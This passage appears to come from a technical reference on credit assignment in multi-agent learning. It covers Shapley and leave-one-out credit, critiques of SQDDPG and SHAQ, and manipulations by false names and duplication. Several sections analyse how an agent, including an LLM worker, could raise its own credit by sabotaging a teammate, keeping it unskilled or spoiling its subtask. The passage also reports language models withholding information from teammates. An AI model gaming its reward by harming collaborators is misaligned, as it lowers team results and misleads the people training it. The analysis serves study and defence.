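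*COSAC*, by Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), gives a more recent version, which builds on the aristocrat utility that David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed in 2001. This utility takes the team reward and subtracts its average over the actions the agent might have taken, with everyone else's actions held fixed. If A currently chooses the relay half the time, the average is 9, so A gets 1 for the relay and −1 for working alone. B has only one option and gets 0. These credits don't add up to the team reward of 10 or 8, but they favour the relay, which earns the team more.

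Deshmukh and colleagues extend this utility to teams whose members act in a fixed order, with later agents responding to earlier ones. On science questions answered by a team of language models, their method had 17% lower regret (reward lost during training) than the best comparable method. On Python programming, its regret was 61% lower than that of a method that gives every agent the team reward. The team reward is also aligned, so the improvement on Python programming presumably comes from less noise. The method estimates credits from a simple fitted model of the reward, so errors in that model can make the credits less aligned.

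An agent's credit is aligned with the team reward only if the agent cannot influence the term subtracted from that reward. *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* guarantees this alignment for wonderful life utilities only when the system is "constraint-aligned", which loosely means that removing an agent wouldn't affect the rest of the system. If agent A's behaviour could change what agent B would earn in A's absence, A's leave-one-out credit would no longer match changes in the team reward.

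Alignment also applies only to changes by one agent at a time. If both robots in the original relay game are idle, neither can raise its leave-one-out credit by starting alone.

### What the SQDDPG and SHAQ papers prove

The argument in the SQDDPG paper comes down to one line:

max v(N) = max Σ xᵢ = Σ max xᵢ

Here xᵢ is agent i's Shapley credit. The maximum in the middle is over all the agents' policies together, while each maximum on the right is over one agent's own policy. The first equality holds because the credits add up to the team reward. The second would hold if each agent's credit depended only on its own policy. Wang and colleagues write the credit as a function of the state and the agent's own action, which suggests that it does. But in the example, B has only one policy, and its credit is 5 or 1 depending on what A does. A's highest credit is 7, so the sum on the right is 12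 or 8, neither of which equals the best team reward of 10.

The paper's main theorem is that the full team at its best earns at least as much as the combined earnings of any separate groups it could be split into, each at its own best. This holds in the example, where the team can earn 10 and the two robots separately can earn 6 and 0. But both the relay and working alone are options for the full team, so the theorem has no bearing on the choice between them.

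Wang and colleagues also make the weaker claim, which doesn't depend on convexity, that with a small learning rate each agent reaches a local maximum of its credit and the team reward converges to a local maximum. This fails too, because once A always works alone, its credit is as high as it can get, yet the team would earn more if A relayed even slightly more often. Wang and colleagues also suggest that Shapley credit guarantees the best team reward, while a shared reward does not. In this example the opposite is true, because splitting the reward equally gives A 5 for the relay and 4 for working alone.

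The SHAQ paper states its premises more explicitly. For each policy A could follow, it calculates A's credit assuming that A's teammates respond as well as they can. Its central claim is that the agents' highest possible credits add up to the highest possible team reward. To prove this, Wang and colleagues assume that a single policy maximises an agent's marginal contribution to every coalition.

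The example violates this assumption. Without B, A does best by working alone (6 instead of 0). With B, A does best in the relay (10 instead of 8). If A could use the better policy in each case, its credit would be (6 + 10)/2 = 8, but no single policy earns it more than 7. B's highest credit is (10 − 6)/2 = 2. A's 7 and B's 2 add up to 9, but the team could earn 10.

Wang and colleagues defend the assumption with their own example. An agent picks two numbers, each from 0, 0.15 and 0.25. Its contribution to a partner is greatest when the numbers add up to 0.5, and its contribution when acting alone increases with the total. The largest total available is 0.5, so the same choice is best in both cases. The assumption can therefore hold, but whether it does depends on which numbers the agent can pick. If the agent could also pick 0.5, the best total when acting alone would be 1, the best total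 with the partner would still be 0.5, and the highest credit would go to a total of 0.75.

The SHAQ paper proves that its update rule converges to the best joint policy, but the proof depends on this same result and also requires each agent's credit to be a rescaled copy of the team's value. Much of the alignment between individual credit and team value is therefore assumed rather than proved. Wang acknowledges in his thesis that, under the single-policy assumption, Shapley credit leaves each agent's optimal policy unchanged and mainly makes the division of credit fair.

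Wang and colleagues also conclude that under SHAQ "no agents have incentives to deviate from the grand coalition". This claim is about leaving the team. When A works alone, it still has no incentive to leave, since it gets 7 by staying and would get 6 by leaving.

The theory is most clearly right for a team where the single-policy assumption holds, as it does for a robot that simply learns to carry parcels faster. The policy that maximises the robot's credit is then also best for the team.

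Under another reading, a coalition's value is the best its members could do, whatever A is currently doing, so v(A) = 6, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 10. The credits are 8 and 2, which add up to the best possible team reward and are in the core. A can't gain by working alone, because its best solo result already counts, or by joining the relay, because the credits are fixed. This is a sound way to divide the best reward once the team has found it.

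The claim also mostly holds if an agent can use a different policy for each coalition, so that A relays when B is present and works alone when B is absent. A's behaviour in the full team then affects only v(N), and every agent's credit rises by 1/n of any gain in the team reward. But both papers rule this out. The SHAQ paper assumes that an agent's policy is the same in every coalition, and SQDDPG's network evaluates the same action by A with and without B.

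The SHAQ algorithm handles the example better than its theory does. If the relay is A's preferred action, A's credits match the earlier calculation, 5 for the relay and at most 3 for working alone, because SHAQ fits them to what the full team earned. The algorithm could still get stuck if A started out preferring to work alone. If the robots' credits were 4 each at that point, getting stuck would require a factor above 1.5 on the less preferred action. In one StarCraft battle, the learned factor settled at about 1.10.

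### When the shares have to add up

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) models a team in which each member chooses how hard to work and bears the cost of its own effort. Pay depends only on the team's total output, because nobody can see who did what. As Rasmusen states a well-known economic theorem about such teams, no contract that pays out the whole output to the members can get them to choose the efficient levels of effort, which maximise output minus costs.

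Border's *Moral hazard in teams* gives a short version of the argument. At the efficient level of effort, the output gained from a little more effort equals the disutility to the member who makes it. A member will work at that level only if it receives all of any extra output. With two members, each extra unit of output would have to be paid out twice. Border labels this a "Fake Proof" because it covers only pay rules without sudden jumps.

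Roughly, the general argument is that if any one member slacks off a little and output falls by a small amount ε, that member saves about ε in effort. Deterring this requires cutting the member's pay by about ε. But the rule has no information about who slacked off, so everyone's pay has to fall by that much. Total pay for the n members then falls by about n times ε while output falls by only ε, so the shares no longer add up to the output.

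Suppose two team members each choose an effort e, which adds e to output and costs them e²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each, which leaves a surplus of 2 − 1 = 1. If they split the output equally, each gets only half of what extra effort adds, so each chooses an effort of ½ and the surplus falls to 0.75. Holmstrom's solution is to bring in an outsider, so that the members' payments don't have to add up to the output. The outsider could pay each member 1 if output reaches 2, and otherwise pay nothing and keep the output.

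The assumptions of Holmstrom's theorem rarely fit a trained team, so the theorem doesn't show that Shapley credit misleads A because its shares add up exactly. Agents with one shared reward usually have no private cost of effort. Without such costs, equal shares of the team reward add up exactly and still give every agent a reason to raise it. A credit rule can also use coalition values, which Holmstrom's contracts can't. In the effort example, Shapley credit would pay each person exactly what they had added, which is efficient and adds up to the output. Credits used in training also aren't money that someone has to pay, so they needn't add up to the team reward.

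The theorem becomes relevant when agents have their own costs, such as a penalty for each agent's energy use, and the algorithm can use only the total output.

Marden and Wierman prove a result closer to designed agents in *Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control*. They show that one can't design agent utilities that always add up to the total and also guarantee that the best outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Equal division of the whole team reward does both, so the result can't apply to every rule. In *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems*, they restrict the utilities to ones that are also local and scalable, which roughly means that an agent's utility may depend only on its own part of the system.

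One experiment in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* uses this kind of local reward. Each agent chooses a night, and each night produces a reward that depends on how many agents chose that night. Those agents split the reward equally. Since the agents are interchangeable, each agent's share is also its Shapley credit.

In a made-up example, two agents choose Friday and earn 10 between them, while two others choose Monday and earn 4. If one Monday agent moves to Friday, Friday becomes overcrowded and its three agents earn 9 between them, while the agent left on Monday earns 2. The move raises the agent's Shapley credit from 2 to 3 but lowers the team reward from 14 to 11. Its leave-one-out credit would have fallen from 2 to −1.

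## Gaining credit by making teammates less useful

Since robot A's credit is ½[v(A) + v(AB) − v(B)], it can gain by working alone or by lowering v(B). Yang and colleagues argue that neither duplicating nor sabotaging a teammate's work benefits an agent under Shapley credit, because duplication brings almost no credit and sabotage lowers the coalition values, leaving less to divide. They list this among their framework's guarantees and use it to answer the worry that one agent might suppress the others to inflate its own credit. Their claim about duplication is mostly wrong, and their claim about sabotage holds only if the harm disappears when the saboteur is removed.

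### Duplicated work

Suppose agent A does a job worth 1 and agent B does nothing useful, so their Shapley values are 1 and 0. If B learns to do the same job, and doing it twice adds nothing, each agent gets ½. B has taken half of A's credit without changing the team reward. Leave-one-out credit would be 0 for both agents, so the claim that duplication earns almost nothing fits leave-one-out much better than Shapley.

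In the paper's data-analysis example, if a score of 1 requires the Planner, the Database agent and the Analyst, each gets 1/3 of the credit. If the Planner learns to run the queries itself, only the Planner and the Analyst are necessary, so they get 1/2 each and the Database agent gets 0. The Planner gains 1/6 by reproducing the query results, although Yang and colleagues say it doesn't gain credit by "reproducing or suppressing the Database's outputs".

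If B only copies what A wrote, however, B has nothing to copy when A is absent, so v(B) = 0 and B gets no credit. The replay that Yang and colleagues propose would detect this copying, but masking could miss it because B's copy of A's answer stays in the record.

The Shapley value gives agents credit for duplicated work even in a team where no agent ever fails. When agents might fail, one can defend this credit on the grounds that a second agent who can do the job is a useful backup.

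Duplication also gives the original agent a reason to keep a substitute out. *Incentives to Invite Others to Form Larger Coalitions* (Zhang and Zhao, 2020) studies games where players can join only if invited. In its example, players 1 and 3 can each do the same job, which is worth 1, and only player 1 can invite player 3. Player 1's Shapley value is ½ if it sends the invitation and 1 if it doesn't. The team loses nothing without player 3, since player 1 does the job anyway. But if the two were worth 1.2 together, keeping player 3 out would reduce the team's value by 0.2 and still raise player 1's credit from 0.6 to 1.

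Zhang and Zhao address this by counting a player's contribution only in coalitions that include whoever invited it. Player 1 then gets 1 whether or not it sends the invitation, and player 3 gets nothing. They prove that under this rule inviting others never lowers a player's credit, if each player has at most one possible inviter and extra players never reduce the total. A planner that decides which workers to call is in a similar position to player 1, but the rule would give a worker no credit for work the planner could have done itself.

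### A smaller reward and a larger share

An agent can raise its credit by sabotaging a teammate. Suppose two robots would earn 6 each alone and 10 together, so that v(A) = v(B) = 6 and v(AB) = 10. Each gets a credit of 5. If A permanently disables B, the values become v(A) = 6, v(B) = 0 and v(AB) = 6, and A's credit becomes ½(6 + 6 − 0) = 6. There is less to divide, as Yang and colleagues say, but A's credit rises because it now gets the whole amount.

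If A's behaviour lowers what B would earn alone by b and lowers the team reward by t, and v(A) stays the same, then A's credit changes by

½(b − t)

and B's changes by −½(b + t). In the example b = 6 and t = 4, so A gains 1 and B loses 5. Sabotage therefore pays whenever B's lost stand-alone value is greater than the team's loss. The player who ruined the other left glove in the glove game gained in much the same way.

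An agent's Shapley value depends on its marginal contributions, not on the total as such, so the argument about the shrinking total fails. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) discusses strong monotonicity, a property that Young used in 1985 to characterise the Shapley value. It requires that a player's credit not fall if none of its marginal contributions falls. When A disables B, A's contribution to the empty coalition stays at 6 and its contribution to B rises from 4 to 6. The Shapley value therefore can't reduce A's credit, however much the team loses. Strong monotonicity gives an agent no reason to underperform, but it doesn't prevent an agent from gaining credit by making a teammate underperform.

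Basteck and Huettner also prove that, under the Shapley value, a group of players can't gain by lowering its own joint value while everything else stays the same, or by shifting value among its members in a way that leaves outsiders' contributions unchanged. Disabling B violates both conditions, because B is the outsider and its stand-alone value changes.

In their example of a successful manipulation, three advertising channels have a joint score of 54. The managers of email and search misreport the figures so that display advertising seems to add 12 fewer points when combined with email alone. The joint score is still 54, but email and search together gain 2 points of credit, and display loses 2. With three or more players, equal division is the only efficient and symmetric rule that prevents every manipulation of this type.

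### Disabling a teammate or making it dependent

Disabling B completely raises A's credit only if the two robots' abilities overlap. Complete disabling makes b = v(B) and t = v(AB) − v(A), so A gains only if v(A) + v(B) is more than v(AB). In the relay game, where neither robot can earn anything alone, A would lose its whole credit of 5 by disabling B. More generally, an agent never gains credit by completely disabling its teammate in a convex two-agent game.

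However, convexity doesn't prevent partial suppression. Suppose A earns 2 alone, B earns 6 alone and they earn 10 together, which gives credits of 3 and 7. A then deletes B's maps. B can still follow A around, so the team earns 9, but B would earn only 2 alone. Both games are convex, and A's credit rises from 3 to ½(2 + 9 − 2) = 4.5. Making a teammate dependent can increase an agent's credit more than disabling it, because the teammate stays useful to the team but can earn much less alone.

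The same rule applies to larger teams, with an average in place of a single comparison. If A suppresses B and coalitions without B keep their values, one can calculate A's gain as follows:

1. Take all the orders of arrival in which B comes before A.
2. For each order, work out how much the suppression costs the agents who arrive before A, and how much it costs the same group once A has joined.
3. Subtract the second cost from the first, average the results and halve the average.

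The halving is there because B comes before A in half of all orders.

Other teammates may gain credit too. Suppose one robot working alone earns 6, any two earn 10 together, and all three earn 12, so each gets a credit of 4. If robot A disables robot B, the team reward falls to 10, and A and the third robot, C, get 5 each. C's credit rises as much as A's even though C did nothing, so training on that credit doesn't reward C for helping B recover.

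### When the harm disappears with the saboteur

So far, B has stayed disabled even in the coalition without A. But v(B) should be what B would earn if A weren't there. If A was only blocking B, removing A unblocks B, so v(B) is still 6. The table compares the two cases.

| Case | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | A's Shapley credit | B's Shapley credit | A's leave-one-out credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
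| Both work normally | 6 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| A disables B, but B recovers without A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A disables B, and B stays disabled without A | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the second row, A's credit falls from 5 to 3. This is the best defense of Yang and colleagues' method, and it covers many ordinary kinds of sabotage. For example, if A sends B a misleading message, Yang and colleagues' replay removes the message along with A. A therefore has no reason to send it, although B's credit also falls to 3 through no fault of its own.

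Sabotage therefore raises A's credit only if enough of the harm to B remains when A is absent. If a fraction p of B's loss remains, A's credit is 3 + 3p, so in this example A gains if p is more than two thirds.

When the harm lasts, leave-one-out credit rewards sabotage more than the Shapley value does, rising from 4 to 6 while Shapley credit rises from 5 to 6. With two agents, leave-one-out credit changes by b − t, twice the change in Shapley credit. Both rules therefore reward sabotage in the same two-agent cases, but leave-one-out credit doubles the reward, and it also doubles the penalty for temporary sabotage. Its alignment with the team reward depends on A being unable to affect what B would earn without A, and lasting sabotage lets A do that.

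Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, prove that a training signal keeps this alignment as long as the expected value of the subtracted term, called the baseline, doesn't depend on the agent's own output. They also show that if absence means deletion, only the leave-one-out term in Shapley's formula has this guarantee. If absence means averaging over what the absent agent would usually have written, every term has it, and so does the Shapley value, as long as the agents act at the same time without seeing each other's outputs. With averaging, A gains nothing from suppressing B that it wouldn't also gain under the shared reward, because no coalition is ever without A or B. But the credit then measures only how A's output compares with its usual output, not the value of having A on the team.

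### How harm survives removal

Shapley credit calculations remove an agent from a particular point in time, which doesn't undo what the agent did before then. Suppose the two robots work for ten steps, the values in the table apply to each step, and the algorithm computes Shapley credit at every step from the current state. In step 1, A breaks B's wheel while continuing its own work. Removing A at that step would have saved the wheel, so A's credit is 3. In each of the other nine steps, B's wheel is already broken and removing A doesn't repair it, so A's credit is 6.

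A's total credit over the episode is 57, compared with 50 for normal work, while the team's total falls from 100 to 60. If the algorithm instead removes A from the beginning of the episode, B earns 60 without A, and A's total credit is only 30. An agent therefore has a reason to break the wheel if it trains on the sum of its step-by-step credits, but not if it trains on credit for the whole episode. The two totals differ despite additivity because B's later values depend on what A did earlier.

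Even within a single exchange, masking an agent can leave in place the harm it did to a teammate. This can happen with SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?*. Suppose two workers each independently find the answer to 60% of questions, and either reply is enough, so the team is right 84% of the time. The planner never knows the answer itself. Worker A then starts to phrase its replies in a way that leads the planner to send worker B a useless subtask, and the team's accuracy falls to 60%. When SHARP masks A, B's useless reply is still in the record, so the masked team is never right.

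| Measure (averages) | Normal work | A spoils B's subtask, with masking | A spoils B's subtask, with a rerun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team accuracy | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy without A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| A's leave-one-out credit | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0 |
| A's reward in SHARP, without the tool reward | 0.97 | 1.08 | 0.54 |

A's reward goes up even though SHARP also rewards every agent for a correct final answer. If the method reran B without A, the same spoiling would cut A's reward nearly in half. Training could reinforce the spoiling directly, because A's own reply changes the baseline in the same episode. CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, avoids this problem for its Thinker by having the Solver write a new answer without the Thinker's text.

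Harm can also build up over training. If A does all the work, B never practises and learns less. Suppose that with practice B would have earned the usual 6 alone and 10 together with A, but without practice B earns 1 alone and the two earn 7 together. A's credit is then ½(6 + 7 − 1) = 6 instead of 5. Replaying episodes can't correct this, because the replay runs B's present policy, which lacks the skill.

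However, training doesn't necessarily reward A for keeping B unskilled, even if A ends up with more credit. A typical update compares A's possible actions given B's current policy, without accounting for how they affect what B learns later. A is more likely to reach this position as a side effect of learning to work alone, when that is already rewarded, as it was in the earlier robot example. B then falls behind, which makes cooperation less useful and gives A more reason to work alone. An algorithm that accounts for how its teammates learn could learn to keep B unskilled because doing so increases A's later credit.

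Ben-Gal and Tong analyse a simple case of agents crowding each other out under a different credit rule, in which a router chooses one agent's answer and only that agent receives the reward. If the router chooses agent 1 with probability 0.8 and both agents are right, agent 1 gets 0.8 on average, although the team would do just as well without it. Agent 2 gets a training signal in only a fifth of the episodes. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule pushes each agent to take reward from its competitors. In all eight small simulated systems they tested, it led to a lower team reward than sharing the reward did. They couldn't statistically detect the bias with language models.

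A learned critic can also undervalue a suppressed teammate. If B has been idle in nearly all the training data, the critic may predict 0 for B alone even when B could earn 6. In a StarCraft battle that Wang describes, the SHAQ algorithm gave almost no credit to a unit that had left the fight, while QMIX gave its highest credit to a unit that had fled. SHAQ's low credit is reasonable for what the unit was doing. But a unit that a teammate had crowded out of the fight would look much the same, and a low credit would then be a poor estimate of what it could earn alone.

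A biased critic doesn't necessarily reward suppression. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an error in the predicted baseline distorts the measured contribution but leaves the average direction of training correct, provided the critic doesn't use the agent's own output. Shapley Counterfactual Credits subtracts one of its critic's predictions from another, and one of the two uses the agent's action, so their proof doesn't apply to it. The baseline will also be too low as long as the data come from a team in which B is suppressed, so A's credit will overstate A's importance even if training doesn't encourage further suppression.

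### Experiments related to suppression

No published experiment seems to have trained agents on Shapley credit and tested whether one agent learns to suppress another. The examples above show that the incentive can exist, but not how often a learning algorithm would learn to exploit it.

The closest experiments come from federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model without exchanging their data. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) designed two attacks on the scores that measure each participant's contribution. In one, the attacker sends a manipulated model update to raise its own score. In the other, it tries to lower a chosen participant's score. They used three scoring methods, including leave-one-out credit and an approximation of the Shapley value, and report that both attacks worked in a range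 of settings.

This is good evidence that a participant can manipulate Shapley-based scores, including another participant's, but weaker evidence about suppression by learning agents. The attackers deliberately optimised their updates against the score, and the attacks aim to leave the shared model's performance largely intact, whereas the robot sabotage reduces the team's result by 4 out of 10. One similarity to the broken wheel is that scores are calculated round by round, so leaving out a participant's latest update doesn't undo the effects of its earlier ones on the shared model.

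Language models sometimes withhold help even when doing so gains them nothing. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested teams of ten identical agents that needed information from each other to complete tasks. Sending information was free, and the agents were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. Teams of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple cooperative program, while teams of the weaker o3-mini completed 50% as many.

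To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated the requests and the answers separately. When the system answered all requests, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini each reached more than 90% of the program's result, but when it made all the requests and left the agents to answer, they reached only 15–19%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that these models withhold or delay information. That fits GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45% of requests in the ordinary game. It fits o3-mini less well, because o3-mini answered about 95% and did much better when it made its own requests. It may have performed poorly because it received too many automatic requests.

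None of the models in the experiment was trained on Shapley credit, which would often discourage this behaviour. If A withholds information, A's credit falls, because v(AB) drops while v(B) stays the same: B wouldn't have had the information without A. But withholding can raise A's credit if the algorithm recomputes credit during the episode. In this game, B keeps any information that A sends, so sharing it in an early round raises what B could earn without A in later rounds. The calculation is then the same as with the deleted maps, where A's credit was 3 if B had its own maps and 4.5 if B had to follow A.

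A tool for detecting suppression might start by measuring how one agent's actions change its teammates' behaviour. In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) measure how much an agent's action changes the certainty of its teammates' next decisions, averaged over different orders of action. They use this measure to analyse trained agents without needing the reward. In their introductory example, one player opens a lock and the other becomes more certain to take the newly opened path. But a player with two paths would also become more certain of its next move if a teammate blocked one of them. The measure could therefore show that one agent influenced another, and one would still have to compare rewards to find out whether the influence was harmful.

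The test proposed earlier, which freezes all the teammates and trains only A, would detect sabotage within an episode but miss the loss of practice, because frozen teammates don't learn. To measure that loss, one could train two copies of B from the same starting point, one alongside A and the other alongside a partner that leaves it work to do. If the copy trained with A earned much less reward alone than the other copy did, and A's credit was higher when calculated with that copy than with the other, A would have gained from B's lack of practice.

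## Splitting, copying and collusion

The Shapley value depends on the list of players as well as on what each coalition earns. An agent that can enter the list twice may raise its total credit without helping the team or interfering with a teammate. Almost all the research on this kind of manipulation concerns markets for training data, weighted voting and blockchain payments, where one owner can easily open several accounts. The results apply to a team of learning agents only if an agent can create, copy or rename players.

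### One agent under two names

*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) gives an example in which an agent gains credit by registering as two players. Suppose agents A and B are both necessary for a reward of 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A registers as two players, each holding part of what A brought, all three players are necessary and each gets 1/3. A now collects 2/3 and B's credit falls to 1/3, although the team still earns 1. In a data market, A could do this by selling the two halves of a set of translations under separate names.

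An agent can increase its total credit by copying itself when the agents can replace each other. If either A or B is enough for a reward of 1, each gets 1/2. If A adds an exact copy of itself, any one of the three players is enough, and A and its copy together get 2/3.

The orders of arrival explain both results (this is the reference's own argument). Parts that only work together add nothing until the last of them arrives, so splitting in effect makes A arrive later. Among copies, only the first to arrive adds anything, so copying in effect makes A arrive earlier. Arriving later increases A's credit if A adds more to large coalitions, as in a convex game, and arriving earlier increases it if A adds more to small ones. The wrong manipulation reduces A's credit. For example, if A copies itself when both agents are necessary, the game becomes the glove game with B holding the only left glove,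 and A's two copies get a total of 1/3.

In a submodular game, an agent's marginal contribution never increases as the coalition grows, which is the reverse of convexity. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that copying in such a game never lowers the combined Shapley value of an agent and its copies, provided a copy adds nothing to a coalition that already has the original. This total approaches what the agent would earn alone as the number of copies grows, and the first copy brings the largest gain.

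In their example, an agent adds 3 on average if it joins first, 2 if it joins second and 1 if it joins third, so its Shapley value is 2. If the agent makes one copy of itself, the earlier of the two joins first, second or third with probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, instead of 1/3 each. Their combined Shapley value rises to 7/3, and adding more copies can't raise the total above 3.

### How much a split can gain

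If all n players are necessary and one of them splits into k necessary parts, its combined share of the reward rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1), an increase by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1).

*Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig, 2023) gives an example with cryptocurrency exchanges. Three providers each run one market, and a trader can profit only by going through all three, so each provider's Shapley share is 1/3. One provider then invents a new token and replaces its market with two, so traders must buy the new token in one and sell it in the other. That provider's share rises to 1/2, as the formula predicts for n = 3 and k = 2. The longer route also costs more in transaction fees, so the manipulation wastes some money as well as redistributing it.

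A gains less from each additional name than from the one before. With two agents, A's total rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then to 3/4 and 4/5. If every extra name costs 0.1, the second is worth buying because it adds 0.17, but the third is not because it adds only 0.08. Burnat and Davidson point out that any fixed cost per name eventually makes further splitting unprofitable, though it may not prevent the first split.

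They also prove that no rule can both give every reported player its exact Shapley value and ensure that nobody gains by using false names. This holds even if every coalition earns either 0 or 1. The first requirement fixes all the payments, and in the example with A and B those payments violate the second. The theorem therefore does not rule out other division rules that resist false names.

### Splits that lose credit

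Splitting can also backfire, most clearly in weighted voting. Each party has a number of votes, and a coalition has value 1 if its votes reach a quota and 0 otherwise. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (Aziz, Bachrach and colleagues, 2014) considers three parties with two votes each, one of which splits into two parties with one vote each.

| Votes needed | Shapley value before the split | Combined Shapley value after the split |
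| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

When six votes are needed, every party is necessary, and splitting still increases the party's combined share. When five are needed, a one-vote party is decisive only if it arrives just after both large parties. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so each half of the split party gets 1/12.

Aziz and colleagues prove that splitting in two multiplies a party's Shapley value by at most 2n/(n + 1) and at least 2/(n + 1), where n is the number of parties before the split. The quotas of 6 and 5 therefore give the best and worst possible results for three parties. As n increases, the maximum gain stays below a factor of two, but the maximum loss keeps growing. With ten parties, a split could leave a party with only 18% of its former credit.

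They also prove that deciding whether a profitable split exists is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large games. This is only weak protection against splitting, because the problem becomes easy when the numbers of votes are small, and a learning agent could try a few splits and keep whichever raised its credit.

### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value, called the Banzhaf index earlier, averages an agent's marginal contributions, weighting every coalition equally. Its main advantage here is that splitting an agent in two never changes its raw total.

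To see why, suppose A becomes A1 and A2, and let S be a random coalition of the other agents. Half the time, A2 is absent and A1 adds v(S, A1) − v(S). The other half of the time, A2 is present and A1 adds v(S, A1, A2) − v(S, A2). The average for A2 is the same with the names switched. When we add the two averages, the terms that contain only one part of A cancel, leaving v(S, A1, A2) − v(S), which is what A added before the split.

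The next table, calculated for this reference, shows A's combined credit after it splits or copies itself. Before the manipulation, A's credit was 1/2 under all three rules.

| Game | What A does | Shapley | Raw Banzhaf | Banzhaf rescaled to add up to 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both agents necessary | Splits into two necessary parts | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Both agents necessary | Adds a copy | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |
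| Either agent enough | Adds a copy | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Either agent enough | Splits into two parts that only work together | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 |

Rescaling brings the problem back. In the first row, each of the three players has a raw Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. Multiplying each value by 4/3 makes them add up to the reward of 1, but it also raises A's total from 1/2 to 2/3.

Rescaling the Banzhaf value can create an incentive to split where the Shapley value creates none. Aziz and colleagues give an example with one two-vote party, four one-vote parties and a quota of five. If the large party splits into two one-vote parties, its total Shapley value falls from 2/5 to 1/3, but its total rescaled Banzhaf value rises from 5/17 to 1/3. Its total raw Banzhaf value stays at 5/16.

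The raw values don't fully protect the other agents, however. In the first and third rows, B's raw value drops from 1/2 to 1/4, which weakens B's training signal even though A's total stays the same.

The raw Banzhaf value also fails to resist some splits into three or more. Mazorra Roig proves that it resists any number of copies and any number of parts that only work together. In the two-agent games above, three copies or three necessary parts would reduce A's total to 3/8. But if A can earn 1 alone, it can gain by splitting into three parts, any two of which can do the job. Each part is decisive when exactly one of the other two is present, which is true of half the coalitions it could join. Each part's value is therefore 1/2, and A's total rises from 1 to 1.5, more than the team earned. The Shapley value would leave A's total at 1.

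Resistance to false names also makes the credits very small in large teams. According to Mazorra Roig, if all n players are necessary, a symmetric rule that resists copies and splits can distribute at most n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the reward, which is 75% for three players and about 2% for ten. The raw Banzhaf value reaches this limit. A training algorithm could multiply such small credits by a constant, but the constant must not depend on how many players have registered, or false names may again increase an agent's total credit.

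Other rules resist either copying or splitting, but not both. Han and colleagues show that leave-one-out credit resists copying, because it gives duplicates nothing. But if A splits into two necessary parts, removing either part loses the whole reward, so each part is credited with the full reward of 1 and A's total doubles from 1 to 2.

Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which reduces the weights on small coalitions so that agents no longer gain by copying themselves. When either agent alone is enough, making a copy lowers A's total from 1/2 to 1/3. But the weights on large coalitions stay the same, so A still gets 2/3 by splitting when both agents are necessary.

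### Grouping names before dividing the credit

The other approach is to keep the Shapley value and correct the list of players first. *Multi-Player Agents in Cooperative TU-Games*, by van den Brink and Dietz, studies games in which one agent can control several players. It shows that under one of its rules, the agent-Shapley value, an agent's payoff doesn't change when two of its own players merge. Using such a rule requires knowing which players belong to which agent.

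Burnat and Davidson's quotient mechanism is for data markets, where this information is often missing. It has five steps:

1. Look for evidence that two pieces of data are versions of the same thing, such as identical files, high similarity or a shared source record.
2. Put all linked pieces of data into one cluster.
3. Replace the duplicates in each cluster with a representative, so that ten copies don't have ten times the influence on the trained model.
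4. Calculate the Shapley value of each cluster, treating the clusters as the players.
5. Divide each cluster's credit among the accounts that contributed to it.

An owner provably can't gain from false names if two conditions hold. The manipulation must leave the clusters and their representatives unchanged, and the owner's accounts together must get the same share of each cluster as a single account would. The second condition can easily fail. If the evidence wrongly puts an honest provider in the same cluster as an attacker's three accounts, and every account gets an equal share, the attacker receives 3/4 of the cluster's credit instead of 1/2.

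In the main experiment, eight providers each supplied 60 examples to train a simple classifier, and one provider used false names. The table shows that provider's total payment divided by what it would have received without them, averaged over 50 runs.

| Manipulation | Shapley value of each account | Clusters from similarity or source records | Clusters from true ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
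| Three accounts with different data | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact duplicates under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-duplicates under false names | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The mechanism removes the gain from duplicates but does not address a provider that splits its data among three accounts without repeating any of it. The data then contain no sign that the accounts belong together, so the split can be detected only by knowing who owns them.

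Grouping accounts on poor evidence can reward copying more than not grouping them at all. When Burnat and Davidson falsely linked different providers at a rate of 40% and divided each cluster's credit equally among its accounts, the gain from near-duplicates rose to 2.46, from 1.71 with the ordinary Shapley value. The gain also depends on the similarity threshold. On a set of film reviews, thresholds from 0.78 to 0.90 reduced it to 1.01. A threshold of 0.95 missed the altered copies and left a gain of 1.92, while 0.50 merged unrelated providers and gave 2.02.

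### Several agents acting as one

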